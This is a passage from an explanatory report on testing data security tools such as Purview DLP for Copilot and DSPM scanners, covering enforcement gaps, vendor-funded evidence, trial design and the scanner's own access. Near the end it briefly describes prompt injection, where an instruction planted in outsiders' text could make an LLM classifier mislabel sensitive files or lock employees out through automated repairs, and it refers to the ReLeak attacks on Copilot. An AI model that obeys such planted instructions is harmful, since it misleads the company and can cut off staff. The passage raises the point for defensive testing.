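Practitioners have published more useful evidence about Microsoft Purview, mainly by turning on a control and checking whether it worked. Tony Redmond, who writes about Microsoft 365, tested two new kinds of DLP policy. One stops Copilot from using outside email, the setting that could have blocked the ReLeak attacks, and the other stops employees from sharing files with particular people or domains. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) reports that the policies took days to take effect,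 rather than the several hours he was used to. During the delay, the Purview portal showed synchronization as complete. The policies eventually worked, and Redmond attributes the delay to background processing.

Microsoft says that changes to a Copilot policy can take up to four hours to take effect. Redmond's experience shows that the portal's status can be wrong, though one company's environment can't show how often the delay exceeds four hours. A posture scanner that relied on that status would report a company as protected before it was. Harrow Lamps could instead repeat the invented-word test described earlier until Copilot stops using the test emails.

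*Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) examines a data loss prevention (DLP) policy meant to keep Copilot from processing files labeled confidential. Adam Bertram, who writes technical tutorials, identifies three gaps: citations, files that a user drags into a prompt, and parts of Copilot where enforcement differs. His method is to ask Copilot the same question before and after turning on the policy. Microsoft's documentation confirms the first two gaps. A blocked file can still appear among an answer's sources, so a title such as "Warehouse closure plan" could reveal confidential information even if Copilot never reads the file. DLP also does not scan files that users upload with a prompt.

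Bertram compares the DLP rule with three other controls:

| Control | Where it stops Copilot from processing the content | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption that withholds the right to extract text | Everywhere | Users can't copy text from the file |
| Encryption with a second key held by the company | Everywhere | The company has to run a key service |
| DLP rule for Copilot | Copilot only | None outside Copilot |
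| Label setting that blocks content analysis | Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but not Teams or Copilot Chat | Users lose features such as text prediction and DLP warnings |

The DLP rule also does not change the user's own access. In Bertram's example, an analyst can open confidential board papers because someone gave a project group access three years ago. The rule would stop Copilot from summarizing them, but the analyst, or anyone who took over the analyst's account, could still open them. To fix this, an administrator has to find and remove the old access.

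What these products' protections cover changes often enough that test results go out of date. *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test in Word in which the data loss prevention (DLP) policy blocked summaries, but Copilot could apparently still answer questions about the document in chat. Microsoft now says the policy disables Copilot's functions in Word while a blocked file is open. The policy originally covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage services. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) announces its extension to files stored anywhere, including on a user's own computer.

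Unlabeled files are a larger gap because the rule for stored files matches labels. If a discovery tool finds a payroll file with no label, the rule won't apply until someone adds one. Microsoft plans a control for its Cowork feature that would exclude files Purview has classified as sensitive, even if they have no label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

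*Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* (Bertram, 2026) describes a similar problem with a rule meant to stop employees from pasting sensitive data into AI websites. The policy exists, but an employee can still paste text containing a valid Social Security number. In the activity log, the paste appears under a rule the administrator never wrote. The cause can be an incomplete list of websites, the wrong kind of condition in the rule or an unsupported browser. A rule that never takes effect looks the same in the list of policies as one that works, so Bertram recommends waiting for a blocked paste to appear in the log before approving the policy.

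### Evidence on outcomes

Most evidence that these tools reduce theft and leaks comes from studies that vendors commissioned. Cyera's *IDC Study* reports that customers found and fixed 78% more threats and earned a 441% return over three years. Cyera also advertises 58% fewer data security incidents a year. The research firm IDC based these figures on interviews with Cyera's customers. IDC offers such papers to vendors as a "compelling and holistic financial justification" for investing in their products.

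The study had no comparison group, so its figures can't separate the product's effect from the effects of other changes the customers made at the same time. The estimated reduction in potential breach costs averages $302,178 a year, only about 9% of the estimated total annual benefit of $3.3 million, which also includes savings on staff time, other tools and storage.

Varonis commissioned a similar study, for which Forrester (2024) interviewed four people at organizations that used Varonis's product and built a financial model of an imaginary company resembling those organizations. Four interviews can suggest which benefits are worth measuring, but they are too few to establish how large those benefits usually are.

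Better evidence would include how long customers take to fix problems, how many alerts they close as false, and how many exposures remain a few months later. Cyera quotes the security chief of ChenMed, a healthcare company, on fixing more than 32,000 issues, but that number doesn't show how many issues remained, how many new ones appeared, or how many could have led to harm.

Serious breaches are rare, so it would be hard to measure directly whether a tool reduces them. Suppose a tool cuts a company's annual chance of a breach from 2% to 1%. Researchers would need to follow about 2,300 companies with the tool and 2,300 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting this reduction at the usual 5% significance level. No single vendor's customer interviews cover close to that many companies.

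Breach-cost surveys don't estimate how much a tool would save. Golani cites the average of $4.4 million per breach from the annual report by IBM and the Ponemon Institute as a reason to care about classification accuracy, but that figure covers only companies that had a breach.

Comparing breach costs at companies with and without a tool would show only a correlation. Suppose a breach costs a well-run company $3 million and a badly run one $5 million, and the tool makes no difference. If a survey has equal numbers of each, and 80% of the well-run companies but only 20% of the badly run ones use the tool, the average breach will cost $3.4 million with the tool and $4.6 million without it, so the tool will appear to save $1.2 million.

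A survey of breached companies can also make the opposite error and show a useful tool as harmful. Suppose a group of companies would have had eight breaches costing $1 million each and two costing $10 million each. If a tool prevents six of the $1 million breaches, total losses fall from $28 million to $22 million, but the average cost per breach rises from $2.8 million to $5.5 million.

### How to run a fair trial

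A company can learn much more by testing the products itself, but practitioners disagree about which data to use. *How to Evaluate DSPM Vendors*, a guide from Skyhigh Security, which sells such a product, recommends live data because test environments lack years of nested groups and forgotten sharing links. Hafa advises against live data because a product on trial could expose it. Harrow Lamps could first test the products on a copy of its real folders, groups and sharing links, with invented records in place of the real ones. It could then let only the best product scan one department's live files.

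The company would plant problems in the copy, each with a harmless look-alike:

| Planted problem | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|
| An invented customer's card number in an order note | A parcel number that passes the card-number check |
| An email that mentions an employee's illness | An email about a lamp for treating winter depression |
| A working decoy key in an old support case | A placeholder such as "testkey" in a manual |
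| An account that can read payroll files through two groups and a role | The same chain with an explicit denial at the end |
| An agent that reads outside email and customer records and can send web requests | The same agent with no way to send data or change anything |
| An abandoned agent with a working key | An agent that runs once a quarter |

The decoy key would open an empty account that records every login. If the product tested whether keys work, its login would appear in that record. A login from anywhere else could mean that someone had stolen the key.

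DSPM Software's *How to Run a DSPM POC* adds two tests. Harrow Lamps could hide a copied database outside its official inventory and see whether the product finds it unaided. It could also put the same customer records in two systems and check whether the product classifies them the same way.

The trial could then run as follows:

1. One employee plants the items and keeps the answer key from the vendors and from the people who will score the results.
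2. Each product gets the same permissions, scanning time and help with setup. Afterward, the company's own staff use it for a day without the vendor's engineers.
3. Someone removes the product names from the alerts and mixes them together. Two people independently judge whether each alert is correct, and time how long this takes.
4. The employee with the answer key calculates recall for each type of problem, and precision from the scorers' judgments.
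5. Staff repair a sample of the problems, using each product's own tools where possible. They then try to use the access they removed and scan again.
6. They repeat the check a week later, because a setting may take days to work, and again after three months to see whether the problems have returned.

The number of planted items determines how precise the results are. If *p* is the expected recall and *d* is the acceptable margin of error, the number of true cases needed for 95% confidence is about:

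```
n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²
  = 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²
  ≈ 138
```

Harrow Lamps would therefore need about 138 true cases, not counting harmless files, to estimate a recall near 90% to within 5 percentage points. Skyhigh Security recommends labeling 200 to 500 documents by hand, but if Harrow Lamps chose 500 at random and 2% were sensitive, it would have only ten true cases. If a product found nine of them, its true recall could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%. This is a good reason to plant cases rather than rely on a random sample.

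The 138 cases also have to differ from one another. A product will probably either find all 138 copies of a payroll form or miss them all, so the copies provide little more information than a single one would. Separate estimates for each of five types of data would need about 690 cases.

Comparing products takes even more cases. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a recall of 90% from one of 85%, the company would need about 680 cases per product if each product scanned different items. Testing both products on the same items usually reduces this number, because only the items that one finds and the other misses help to tell them apart. A small company may be able to identify a bad product in a trial but not determine which of two good ones is better.

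### The scanner's own access

A discovery tool needs access to all of a company's data to find everything sensitive in it. At Harrow Lamps, the tool might be able to read the customer database, the payroll files and every mailbox, far more than support-bot can reach. Its account is therefore one of the most privileged non-human identities in the company. Read-only access prevents the tool from changing data, but anyone who stole its credential could still copy that data.

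The risk depends partly on where the scanner runs. DSPM Software describes Cyera's scanner as running in Cyera's cloud and accessing customers' data through read-only connections. Cyera also offers to run it entirely inside the customer's environment, so sensitive data stays there. A scanner in the vendor's cloud is quicker to set up, but an attacker who breaks into the vendor might reach many customers at once.

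Attackers have already used other vendors' access to steal customers' data, as in the Salesloft Drift theft. Sentra's *One Stolen Vendor Key, Every Customer’s Data Exposed* (2026) describes a more recent case in which attackers used keys belonging to Qubole, a trusted vendor, to reach data at one company after another. Neither product was a security scanner, but a scanner with standing access would be vulnerable to the same kind of theft.

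A scanner's results are also useful to a thief, since they show where the most sensitive files are and which accounts can open them. Some products keep more than a list of locations; in the Tolly test, a full scan by IBM's product built a searchable index of personal records. Such an index helps a company tell customers who ask what data it holds about them, but it also gathers scattered records into one place that the company has to protect.

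Some products can automatically repair the problems they find. Cyera's, for example, can revoke access, mask data and start other processes. A scanner that classifies text with a language model may also read text written by outsiders, and an instruction planted in that text might cause the model to label a payroll file harmless. If the model can start repairs, the instruction might cause it to lock employees out of files they need. Harrow Lamps could test for this by including a file with such an instruction in its trial.

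The remedies are much the same as for any other account. The company can use separate accounts for scanning and repairs, accept connections only from the scanner's known addresses, and issue credentials that soon expire. It can also limit what the product's administrators see. Microsoft Purview, for example, has a role that lets administrators edit Copilot's DLP policies but not read employees' prompts or Copilot's responses. When the trial ends, Harrow Lamps should delete the rejected products' accounts, because leaving them in place would be improper offboarding.
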